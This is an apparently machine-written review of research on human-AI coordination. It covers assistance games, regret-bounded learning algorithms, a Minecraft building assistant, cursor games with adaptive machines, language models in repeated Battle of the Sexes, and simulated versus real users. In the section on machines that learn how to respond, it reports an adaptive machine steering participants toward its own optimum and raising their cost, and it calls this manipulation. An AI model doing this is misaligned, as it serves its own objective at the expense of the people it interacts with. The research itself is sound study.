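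In one example, a robot watches a person walk and infers whether walking on the grass is allowed. When it is allowed, a literal human uses the grass half the time and a pedagogic human always does. If the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely and the person takes the pavement, a literal robot assigns a probability of one in three to the grass being allowed, while a pedagogic robot concludes that it is forbidden.

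To see what a mistake costs, suppose the robot must then decide whether to cross the grass, which earns 3 if this is allowed and loses 1 if it isn't. These payoffs are invented. The literal robot crosses even after seeing the person on the pavement, since 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 is positive. The pedagogic robot crosses only if the person did. Their average payoffs are as follows:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
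|---|---|---|
| **Literal robot** | 1 | 1 |
| **Pedagogic robot** | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the order in this table holds in every common-payoff game. Let $U_{LP}$ be the payoff of a literal robot with a pedagogic human, and so on, with the robot's type always first. Then

$$U_{PP} \ge U_{LP} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{PL}.$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is a best response to the human it assumes. The middle one holds because the pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does. A pedagogic robot with a literal human therefore never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human.

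They conclude that the literal assumption is safer, but the theorem doesn't fully support this, because it compares two mismatches that involve different humans and a designer chooses only the robot. In the table, wrongly assuming that the person is literal loses 0.5 and wrongly assuming that they are teaching loses 0.25, so the pedagogic robot is the better choice once more than a third of people teach. With a larger reward for crossing, wrongly assuming that the person is teaching can become the larger loss, so the safer assumption depends on the task and on how many people teach.

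The stronger support for literal robots comes from data on 60 people in an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Participants moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives $2^3 = 8$ possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would see their route and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. Milli and Dragan tested how often each robot identified the correct reward function from these routes.

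As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. With people who were teaching, the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In simulations where the human behaved exactly as the pedagogic model predicts, the pedagogic robot did better.

Part of the explanation is that some people in the teaching group didn't teach as the pedagogic model predicts. It described only 70 per cent of the group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the result with real people, so they must have differed from the model in other ways too.

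A more accurate model of behaviour didn't solve the problem. A mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's moves much better, but a robot that used it was no better at identifying the reward function. Milli and Dragan give an example with two goals and three possible actions to show that better prediction can even lead to worse inference. One model makes the observed actions four times as probable as a second model does, but it gives the true goals a joint probability of only 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the second. (The paper prints a wrong exponent for the second model, which would reverse the result.)

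The example depends on the robot wrongly assuming that both goals are equally common, when one occurs twice as often. The better predictor matches the observed behaviour exactly, but the second model's errors happen to compensate for the robot's mistake. If the robot knew how common each goal was, the figures would be 0.148 for the better predictor and 0.128 for the other. An assistant therefore needs good estimates of both what people usually want and how they act.

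### Learning a code over many rounds

The robots in that experiment saw a demonstration and guessed. An assistant that works with the same person for a long time can also learn from its mistakes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with $T$ rounds. In each round, the human sees the current goal and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The goal can change from round to round. The assistant never sees the goal but does see the reward, which is more feedback than the basic definition provides.

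They measure success by assistance regret, the difference between what the pair earned and a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned:

$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_H^*,\,\pi_A^*} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^*,\pi_A^*;\theta^{(t)}\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}\big).$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the assistant's strategy and $\theta^{(t)}$ is the goal in round $t$. Suppose the best fixed pair would have earned 900 points in 1,000 rounds and the actual pair earned 540. With $\alpha = 1$, the regret is 360. With $\alpha = 1 - 1/e \approx 0.632$, it is about 29.

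Their algorithms guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, so in the long run the pair earns on average at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair would have earned. In the original game with two bowls, this rules out staying in the uninformative equilibrium, which earns 50 per cent. It doesn't rule out the worse equilibria in the version with the distant bowl, where even the bad code earns 0.82, or 84 per cent of the best possible 0.98.

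No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every assistance game unless a widely held conjecture in computer science, that RP and NP differ, is false. This is because a person with few signals can bring about only a few different responses, and choosing which ones to include can be very hard. Suppose a person has six equally likely wishes but only two signals. Dish X satisfies wishes 1 to 3, dish Y satisfies 4 to 6, and dish Z satisfies 2 to 5. X and Y together satisfy all six. If the person and the assistant start with Z because it satisfies the most wishes, adding either of the others brings the total to only five. Once they settle on Z and X, neither of them can improve the result alone. The person has no signal for Y, and the assistant would gain nothing by replacing either dish with Y while the person keeps using the signals in the same way.

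Adding a response helps less when the assistant already has others that satisfy many of the same wishes. This property, called submodularity, lets Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use existing methods to find a good set of responses without checking every pair of strategies. With ten goals and five actions per player, there are $5^{15}$ such pairs, or about 30 billion.

Because the human and the assistant learn separately, they have to coordinate on a good pair of strategies as well as find one. The human's algorithm computes a plan for both players, carries out the human's part and rarely changes the plan. The assistant doesn't know the plan, so for each human action it tries different responses, observes the rewards and adapts quickly when the best response changes.

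This division of labour works because the assistant has an ordinary learning problem as long as the human's strategy stays the same. If the person keeps using red for soup, the assistant soon learns what red means. If both changed codes after every mistake, their codes could keep failing to match, like the players in NestRL's kitchen who both switch recipe. If the human changed codes often, the assistant's experience would also be outdated before it was useful. The paper therefore bounds total regret by the regret of the joint plan plus the assistant's loss from adjusting each time the plan changes, with a small allowance for runs in which it changes unusually often. In effect, the human leads and the assistant follows, unlike in the household game, where the robot committed first.

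With these algorithms, regret grows roughly in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$. It takes 16 times as many rounds to halve it. If the players share a code at the start, regret grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the shortfall takes only four times as many rounds. The shared code works as follows:

1. Before the first round, both players agree on a random string of human actions that means "new plan", and on a way to write any assistant strategy as a sequence of human actions.
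2. When the human's algorithm changes the plan, the human plays the random string.
3. The human then spells out the assistant's new strategy.
4. The assistant follows that strategy until it sees the string again.

With five actions per player and a million rounds, the string is 18 actions long and the strategy takes another 5. The assistant no longer has to discover each new strategy by trial and error. But the players have to agree on a convention beforehand, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether the faster rate is possible without one. A real person would find it easier to state the new plan than to perform 18 arbitrary actions, and could hardly be expected to run the planning algorithm.

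The guarantees also require that the sequence of goals is fixed before play begins, so they don't cover a person who asks for salad because the assistant has just served soup three times. When goals depend on earlier rounds and there are three goals but only two signals, any pair of learning algorithms can, in the worst case, fall short of the best fixed pair by at least a sixth of a point per round. These results are mathematical proofs about what suitable algorithms can achieve, and people may learn very differently.

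### Building a house with a fixed model of the human

Laidlaw and colleagues avoid joint learning by fixing a model of the human and training the assistant to respond to it. Their task is set in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft, where only the human sees the plan of the house. Both the human and the assistant can place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, earning 1 point for each correct change and losing 1 for each incorrect one. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

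Once a model fixes the human's strategy, the assistant no longer has to select an equilibrium. It faces a single-player problem with a hidden goal, and every best response earns the same with that human. If the model always uses the red bowl for soup, the assistant should take a red bowl to mean soup. But if only a proportion $q$ of real people use that code and the rest use the opposite one, the assistant earns $q$ on average, which is better than ignoring the bowls only if $q$ is above one half. The selection problem is now whether the model uses the same convention as the people the assistant will meet.

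PPO, the reinforcement learning method used in the driving studies, still struggled with the single-player problem and produced assistants that built almost nothing. Early in training, most of their blocks were wrong, so they learned to avoid placing any. Even the best version completed only about 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero separates predicting the plan from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and the search uses these estimates to choose an action. With the same human model, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 200 to 158.

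To find a suitable human model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, nine alone and nine with an experienced player as the assistant. They compared eight models, including those below. A lower prediction error means the model better predicted the moves of people building alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, trained only for reward | 6.85 | 100% |
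| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-trained model built too fast and didn't act like a person. Pure imitation predicted individual moves best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. A model that combined imitation with planning came close to people in both speed and individual moves. Assistants trained with this kind of model also did best when paired with the other models, and assistants trained with purely reward-based models did worst. As in Milli and Dragan's experiment, the model that best predicted people's actions wasn't the most useful one for the assistant.

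In the main test, 16 people each built a house once for practice and then four more times, in random order: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. The final stage of the imitating assistant's training used only nine sessions of human help, so its results may not show how well imitation could work with more data.

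Participants were impressed that the assistant learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the person removed one block, it removed the other excess blocks. Actions like these are easy to interpret because a block that someone removes is probably wrong, whatever else they intend, and a block that someone places usually belongs there. Unlike the colour of a bowl, most actions in this task have a natural meaning, and reversing that meaning would lose points. The results therefore show that an assistant can infer a complex goal from people's work, but they hardly test whether it can cope with an unfamiliar code.

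A best response to a fixed human model also needn't be part of an equilibrium, because the person may gain by changing their behaviour. Someone who discovers that the assistant copies corrections might start fixing one block in each faulty wall and leave the rest to the assistant. The recordings show people working alone or with a human helper, so they can't contain habits that people develop with this assistant. Researchers could record people working with the trained assistant, update the human model and retrain the assistant. If neither side changed any more, the pair would have reached an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

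## Small games that people play against adaptive machines and language models

Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant with a fixed model of a person, so only the assistant adapted. In other experiments, a real person plays with a partner that reacts from moment to moment or from round to round. Some use a continuous game, in which the person moves a cursor to lower a penalty while a machine adjusts its action. Others use repeated two-by-two games with a language model as the partner.

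### A cursor, a bar and two costs

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, recruited people online and asked them to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The participant sets a number $h$ between −1 and 1 by moving the cursor sideways. The machine sets a second number, $m$, which the participant never sees. The bar's height reflects the participant's cost,

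$$c_H(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125},$$

and the machine tries to lower a different cost,

$$c_M(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm.$$

For any $h$, the machine's cost is lowest at $m = h$, so its best response is to copy the person. For any fixed $m$, the person's cost is lowest at $h = m/3 - 2/15$. Both conditions hold only at $h = m = -0.2$, which is the game's unique Nash equilibrium.

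A person who realises that the machine copies them can do better. Substituting $m = h$ turns their cost into $0.4h^2 - 0.16h + 0.096$, which is lowest at $h = 0.2$. This is the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the person leads and the machine follows. The formulas give these costs:

| Point | $h$ | $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
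| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

The Stackelberg point is not a Nash equilibrium, because a person there could cut their cost from 0.080 to 0.044 by moving to about −0.07 if the machine's action stayed fixed. Once the machine adapted, the cost would be 0.108, and a person who kept responding in this short-sighted way would end up at −0.2.

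The cursor game has only one Nash equilibrium, so selection means something different here than in the corridor or the stag hunt, which have several. The experiments test which solution concept (a rule for predicting where play ends) describes the outcome.

### How the machine's speed changes the outcome

In the first experiment, the machine moved part of the way towards its best response 60 times a second:

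$$m^{+} = m - \alpha\,(m - h).$$

The experiment varied the machine's adaptation rate $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ the machine stays at −0.2. At $\alpha = 0.01$ it closes about 45 per cent of the gap between $m$ and a motionless cursor in one second, and at $\alpha = 1$ it copies the cursor at once. Twenty people played two 40-second trials at each of seven rates, in random order. The program sometimes mirrored the controls so that participants couldn't memorise a good position.

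As the rate rose, people's median actions moved from the Nash value to the Stackelberg value. Chasnov and colleagues measured the distances with Cohen's $d$, which divides a difference by the standard deviation. With the motionless machine, people's actions were 0.2 standard deviations from the Nash value and 4.2 from the Stackelberg value. With the fastest machine, they were 3.4 from the Nash value and 0.1 from the Stackelberg value.

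These effects are very large, but the two extremes are the easiest cases. When the machine never moves, or copies instantly, the participant only has to find the lowest point of a fixed curve. People managed this, which shows that they can minimise a cost they see only as a bar. The gradual change between the extremes is more informative because it depends on how people judge a move while the machine is still reacting to it.

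If people adjusted $h$ by gradient descent and treated $m$ as fixed, the machine's speed would make no difference to where play could come to rest. Both players would stop only at the Nash equilibrium. People seem instead to try a move and watch what happens to the bar, which by then includes some of the machine's reaction. Suppose the machine completes a fraction $s$ of its response before the person judges the move. Play then comes to rest at

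$$h = m = \frac{22s - 10}{50 + 10s}.$$

This gives −0.2 for $s = 0$ and 0.2 for $s = 1$. Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the shift by simulating a person who tests small moves in a similar way, more slowly than the machine adapts.

The formula also gives $h = 0$, the machine's optimum, when $s$ is 5/11, or about 45 per cent. A designer who tuned the rate to lower the machine's cost would therefore choose a medium speed, but the participant does best with the fastest machine because it is the most predictable.

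### A display that shows more and helps less

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of showing participants their costs. In the main game, the person and the machine each control two numbers. The person's Nash action sets both of their numbers to −0.25, and their human-led Stackelberg action sets both to +0.25. One group of 30 saw a circle that grew with their current cost. Another 30 saw a grid of 49 dots around the cursor, with lighter dots marking positions where their cost would be lower if the machine's action stayed the same.

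With the circle, people ended near the Nash equilibrium when the rate was 0.001, near zero when it was 0.01, and near the Stackelberg equilibrium when it was 0.1. The machine's cost was lowest at the middle rate, as in the calculation above. With the dots, the overall trend was the same, but play shifted towards the Nash equilibrium, especially at the slower rates. People's costs rose at 0.01, so the extra information seems to have made them worse off there.

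Isa and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The dots show costs with the machine held still, and best responses in a Nash equilibrium are defined the same way, so a person who follows the lighter dots will move towards that equilibrium. But with a fast machine, the colours change as soon as the cursor moves, so people may stop trusting the surrounding dots and watch the colour under the cursor instead.

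But the machine's speed may also have differed between the displays. The program recorded 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the dots. If the machine updated once per sample, as the published procedure implies, the same $\alpha$ made it slower with the dots. At a rate of 0.01, it would have completed 45 per cent of its response in a second with the circle and 21 per cent with the dots. By the same reasoning as before, a person who waited one second to judge a move would settle near 0 with the circle and near −0.13 with the dots. Some of the shift towards Nash could therefore come from the slower machine. Running both displays at the same update rate would show whether it does.

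The cursor game trials were also short, at 25 seconds, so some games may have ended before play had fully settled. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot assists wrist movements and estimates the person's costs during play. Those estimates took about 20 seconds to stabilise for a representative participant.

### Machines that learn how to respond

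In the other two experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine adjusted the rule that connects its action $m$ to the person's action $h$. Within a trial, it was committed to a linear rule such as $m = Lh$, much like a robot with a pre-policy. It changed the slope $L$ between trials. Each experiment had 20 new participants and started with $L = 1$, which means the machine copied the person's action.

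To predict the person's reaction in the second experiment, the machine added a small constant to its rule for one trial and compared the person's median action with that of the previous trial. In theory, a person facing the copying rule lowers $h$ by 0.2 for each unit increase in $m$. Given that reaction, the machine's best rule is $m = 1.17h$. The person then adapts to the new rule, the machine estimates the reaction again, and so on.

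This process should end at about $h = 0.28$ and $m = 0.37$, where each side correctly predicts the other's rule. The person's cost there is 0.060 and the machine's is 0.043, so the machine's attempt to anticipate the person more than doubles its own cost. In the experiment, people's actions ended 1.1 standard deviations from the Stackelberg value and 0.6 from the predicted value, so play moved in the expected direction but stopped short of the prediction.

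In the third experiment, the machine experimented on the participant more directly:

1. It played $m = Lh$ for a 20-second trial and recorded its own median cost.
2. It played a slightly different slope in the next trial and recorded the cost again.
3. It changed $L$ in the direction that had lowered its cost.
4. It repeated these steps for ten pairs of trials.

A person who minimises the bar responds to a slope $L$ with

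$$h = \frac{22L - 10}{35L^2 - 50L + 75}.$$

When the slope $L$ is 1, the person's best action is 0.2. Reducing $L$ to 0.8 lowers that action to 0.13 and the machine's cost from 0.020 to 0.009. At $L = 5/11$, the person's best action and the machine's cost are both 0. The person's cost has risen from 0.080 to 0.096, even though every move was a sensible response to the bar.

People's final actions were 2.5 standard deviations from the Stackelberg value and 0.7 from the machine's optimum. The second difference wasn't statistically significant ($P = 0.07$), which Chasnov and colleagues take as support for their prediction, but the published figures leave some doubt. In such a test, $t$ should roughly equal the difference in standard deviations, $d$, times the square root of the number of observations. The published $t$ and $d$ fit nine or ten observations, not 20. With 20, the same $t$ of 2.1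 would give a $P$ of about 0.05. The evidence that the machine moved people towards its optimum is strong, but the evidence that they reached it is weaker. Variations with other starting slopes, nine different machine optima and differently shaped cost functions showed the same pattern.

The machine needed only a measure of its own cost, not a model of what the person wanted. That cost determines whether the machine assists or manipulates the person. If the designers gave the machine the person's cost function, the same method should lead to the person's optimum, where the bar disappears. Chasnov and colleagues suggest using the method in devices such as exoskeletons, for which designers can choose a cost that reflects the wearer's energy use. How to choose the right cost for an assistant that doesn't know the person's goal is still unsolved.

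Unlike these games, a stag hunt can show whether people try to lead a machine from a worse Nash equilibrium to a better one. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* describes a stag hunt that people played on a board with computer agents. Players took longer to move when the agent learned from its rewards than when it followed a fixed strategy. The researchers suspect that players were trying to guide the learning agent towards the stag, but slow moves alone are weak evidence of that.

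### Football, ballet and taking turns

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) studied the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different equilibria. The game is named after a story about a couple choosing between football and ballet, but the prompts used neutral letters for the two options.

| | Player 2: football | Player 2: ballet |
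|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Going to football together and going to ballet together are both Nash equilibria. A player who deviates alone loses 10 at the equilibrium they prefer and 7 at the other, so the product of the two players' losses is 70 in both cases and neither equilibrium is risk dominant. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player chooses their favourite with probability 10/17. They then match only 48 per cent of the time and expect about 4.1 points each, less than either would get at the pure equilibrium they like less.

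Repeating the game adds many more solutions. Over ten rounds, the players could follow any fixed schedule of football and ballet, and neither would gain by leaving it alone. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such schedules. People often converge on taking turns, which gives both players 85 points. (Akata and colleagues say that taking turns isn't a straightforward equilibrium. It isn't one of the single-round game, but a fixed schedule of turns is an equilibrium of the ten-round game.)

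GPT-4, a model from 2023, didn't take turns. Paired with a program that alternated between the two options, it chose its own favourite in every round, so they matched only half the time and GPT-4 earned 50 points to the program's 35. The result was the same when the researchers relabelled the options, reordered them or replaced points with dollars or coins. When they gradually changed the payoffs to favour the other option, GPT-4 switched and stuck with it.

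GPT-4 often gave way to a partner that never compromised. When player 2 always chose ballet, GPT-4 matched it in 60 per cent of the rounds, which earned that partner 60 points. The stubborn partner thus did much better than the one that offered to share, which would be a bad lesson for a person to learn from an assistant.

Taking turns also requires agreement on who goes first. The alternating program begins with its partner's favourite. When two copies played each other, each chose the other's favourite in one round and its own in the next, so they never matched.

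### Predicting the partner first

Akata and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had failed to notice that its partner was alternating. When they asked it to predict the partner's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards. When it only observed a game between two other players, its predictions were right from round 3. GPT-4 evidently recognised the turn-taking but did not act on it.

In social chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 first predicts the other player's choice and then uses that prediction to choose its own action. With this prompt, GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5. Its choices matched those of the alternating program in 80 per cent of rounds, up from 50 per cent. At that rate, GPT-4 would score 71 points and its partner 65.

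The improvement depended on whether GPT-4 was player 1 or player 2. The 80 per cent figure comes from games in which it was player 1. As player 2, it matched the alternating program's choice in only 30 per cent of rounds, down from 50 per cent without the prompt. Akata and colleagues don't discuss this result in the main text. A prompt that asks for a prediction can help only if the prediction is right, and a wrong guess about whose turn it is can lead the players to choose different options.

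The researchers then recruited 195 people, who each played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants knew that their partner might be a person or a machine, but all of them played against GPT-4. One group faced the ordinary version and the other faced the version that predicts first.

In the Battle of the Sexes, the prompt benefited people modestly. It raised their average score by 0.74 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15), apparently per round. It also made matches more likely, with a regression coefficient of 0.33 (0.15 to 0.51). The regression was probably logistic, in which case this corresponds to an increase from, for example, 50 to 58 per cent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt slightly increased mutual cooperation but had no clear effect on scores.

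Neither the match rate nor the score shows whether the pairs took turns, because a model that gave in more often would improve both. The experiment also had no human-human pairs, so it isn't clear how close the prompted model came to a human partner.

Participants were more likely to think that the prompted model was human. They guessed after the game, so better coordination may have led them to think this, or an early suspicion that they were playing a person may have made them more cooperative. The second explanation is plausible because, in a large preregistered experiment, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people coordinated and cooperated less when ChatGPT made the decisions for their partner. An assistant that identifies itself as a machine, as most people would want, might therefore coordinate less well than GPT-4 did in Akata and colleagues' study.

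### Newer models and the effect of stated payoffs

Later tests with language models on both sides suggest that not all models share GPT-4's stubbornness. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of models played a repeated Battle of the Sexes, and coordination improved over the rounds for every model tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated fairly well in the first round and almost perfectly by the end. GPT-4o reached a moderate level of coordination, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

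Letting players communicate doesn't reliably help them coordinate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), messages between models consistently helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma but tended to hurt in the Battle of the Sexes. This may be because players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can both promise to cooperate, while players in the Battle of the Sexes can use messages to argue for the outcome they prefer. The results also varied a lot with the model and the language of the prompt.

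Two models that always choose the first option will match every time without considering each other, so a high match rate is not by itself evidence of coordination. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) addresses this with two versions of the game. One has the same payoffs as Akata and colleagues' game, and the other swaps which player prefers option A. A model that chooses according to its own payoffs should change its choice between the versions, while one that is biased towards the label "A" should not. The same set of tests includes two stag hunts. By the formula from the first section, a player should hunt the stag if the partner is more than 67 per cent likely to join in, or more than 75 per cent likely in the riskier version.

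The wording of a game can also affect how models play. Another 2026 study recast 2,009 high-stakes AI risk scenarios as two-by-two games and had each of 15 models play against a copy of itself. When the prompt stated the payoffs as numbers instead of only telling the story, the models reached a Nash equilibrium 6.2 per cent more often and the outcome with the highest total payoff 4.1 per cent less often.

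This probably reflects games in which the two outcomes differ. In Akata and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, the single-round Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which yields a total of 10 points, whereas mutual cooperation yields 16. In their Battle of the Sexes, both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria and each yields a total of 17, so a model could get better at finding equilibria without becoming more willing to take turns.

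## Whether results in small tasks carry over to real partners

Language models played the same game differently when only its wording changed, and real use changes much more than the wording. People replace the simulated partners and care about more than the score, the task may involve physical objects, and one person's habits can affect everyone else. Researchers have studied these differences separately, and they have a model but no data for how one person's habits affect everyone else.

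### The same Overcooked agents with proxies and with people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use human proxies to decide which agents are promising. *Who is Helping Whom?* tested the same four agents with both kinds of partner. In Counter Circuit, the kitchen where cooperation is optional, they scored as follows:

| Agent | With proxies | With people, all runs | With people, best teams |
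|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 160 | 41 | 80 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 | 80 |
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 120 |
| FCP | 100 | 23 | 60 |

The proxy scores rank five of the six pairs of agents, since COLE and FCP tie. With people, three of those five rankings reversed. A developer who relied on the proxies would have chosen HSP, which scored 35 points lower than COLE with people.

The proxy scores may not be the same kind of average as the human scores. The human averages cover all runs, but the proxy table doesn't list the number of games. Each soup earns 20 points, so an average over many games would rarely be an exact multiple of 20, yet all eight proxy scores in the paper, across both kitchens, are multiples of 20. The scores of the best human teams are too, so the proxy table may also list top scores. This could explain much of the drop from proxies to people, but not the change in ranking, because COLE also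 leads among the best human teams. The tables give no margins of error, so MEP's 9-point lead over HSP with people may be due to chance. COLE's lead is larger and appears in both human columns.

In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone, the proxies were more reliable. With them, COLE scored 200, MEP and HSP each scored 180, and FCP scored 120. With people, HSP finished slightly ahead of COLE, but the other four pairs that the proxies had ranked kept their order. The kitchen's layout determines who passes what, so a proxy has less room to behave unlike a person.

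In Counter Circuit, a proxy also has to match people's habits about when to pass things. COLE's teams made about 1.5 useful handovers per soup with proxies and 0.5 with people, so the agent seems to have settled into a different way of working with each. The handover figures may not be fully reliable, though, because MEP's figures with proxies are identical to its self-play figures in both kitchens, which looks like a copying error.

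### What a clone of Hanabi players keeps

A proxy can also be accurate in common situations but wrong in rare ones. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the human Hanabi games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. They measured its convention gap, which is how much less often plays fail than the literal content of the hints predicts. The table compares the clone's gap with people's, in percentage points.

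| Card played | People | Clone of people |
|---|---|---|
| Newest card, just after a colour hint pointed to it | 51 to 52 | 59.9 |
| Card played just after a colour hint pointed to another card | 61.3 | −5.7 |
| Card played just after a rank hint pointed to another card | 41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, never hinted | 48.8 | −32.0 |
| Older card, never hinted | 43.2 | −17.6 |

The clone learned the common convention that a colour hint means "play this card". It showed no sign of benefiting from hints that point to one card to get the partner to play another, such as the finesse. When it played its newest card and no hint had touched that card, the play failed 95.5 per cent of the time.

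For comparison, Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone of the level 5 off-belief agent in the same way on the same amount of data. The pattern of its convention gaps correlated with the original's at 0.93, and at 0.97 with 20,000 games. Cloning can therefore preserve conventions that appear often enough. In the 1,752 released games that met the study's criteria, people played an unhinted card right after a hint to another card only 229 times, or about once in eight games.

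The choice of partner weakens this test. The clone of human players scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so the researchers paired it with level 5, which rarely uses indirect hints. Even a clone that had learned the finesse perfectly would have misread this partner, as people apparently did when they played with rule-based agents.

Fukushima and Puphal argue that the partner can't explain the whole result, because the clone of level 5 had a gap of +2.6 points on unhinted newest cards with the same partner. But that clone had little chance to learn the finesse, so it had little to misread. Still, the clone of people did much worse than real people had done with rule-based agents, which suggests that poor imitation also played a part. A test with a partner who uses the finesse would separate the two causes.

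The proxies in the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge may be better because they learned from a much larger collection of games. If indirect hints were equally common in the collection's 101,096 two-player games, those games would include about 13,000 plays of unhinted cards in response to such hints. Fukushima and Puphal didn't measure these proxies. Until someone does, a high score with them is better evidence about common conventions than about the finesse.

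### Simulated customers and real ones

Developers of language-model assistants face the same problem when they use one language model to play the user for another. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. In each task, a customer wants something from an airline or a shop, such as a changed booking. The assistant can search and edit a database but must follow the company's rules. The people played the customer in the same 165 tasks as the simulators, with the same assistant.

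The index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four cover customers' behaviour: their communication style, and how they give information, ask for clarification and react to errors. The fifth compares the assistant's success rates, and the sixth compares customers' ratings. For each measured behaviour, the score is twice the smaller of the two frequencies, people's and the simulator's, divided by their sum. If people use polite phrases in 20 per cent of messages and a simulator uses them in 10 per cent, the score is 2 × 10/30, or 67 out of 100.

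Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Simulators were too cooperative and too alike, and tended to give all the information at the start. When the assistant made a mistake, simulators quietly tried something else, while people were more likely to object. As a result, assistants succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

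More capable models weren't necessarily better simulators. GPT-5 scored 72.4, slightly below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four models specially trained to simulate users or behave like people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

The size of the problem depends on what a developer needs from the simulator. The best score for communication style was only 60.8, compared with 87.4 between groups of people. But the assistant's success rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from those with people by about 10 percentage points, averaged over groups of tasks of similar difficulty, versus 8 points between groups of people. GPT-4o was a fairly good guide to success rates even though it communicated very differently. The people were also playing a part, as crowd workers with written instructions and no real flights at stake.

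A habit such as giving all the information at once matters more if developers use the simulator for training. If the simulated customer always opens with the booking number, the new date and the reason for the change, the assistant can act immediately and has no reason to learn to ask questions. A real customer who just writes "I need to change my flight" is then following a different convention from the one the assistant learned. Zhou and colleagues didn't train assistants, so this is an inference from how their simulators behaved. It matters in practice because, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), developers who train assistants with simulated users usually have a language model play the user.

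*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 user simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between their behaviour and that of real users. The gap varied with the model and the kind of behaviour. Simulators with complementary behaviour came closer to real users when combined than either did alone, which resembles the use of varied training partners in Overcooked.

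*SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. When simulators received a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgements, where 1 would mean the same order. The rank correlation between proxy and human scores for the four agents in Counter Circuit is about −0.1. Four agents are too few for a precise comparison, but the contrast shows that each proxy has to be checked against people on the task in question.

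### When people prefer the partner that doesn't score higher

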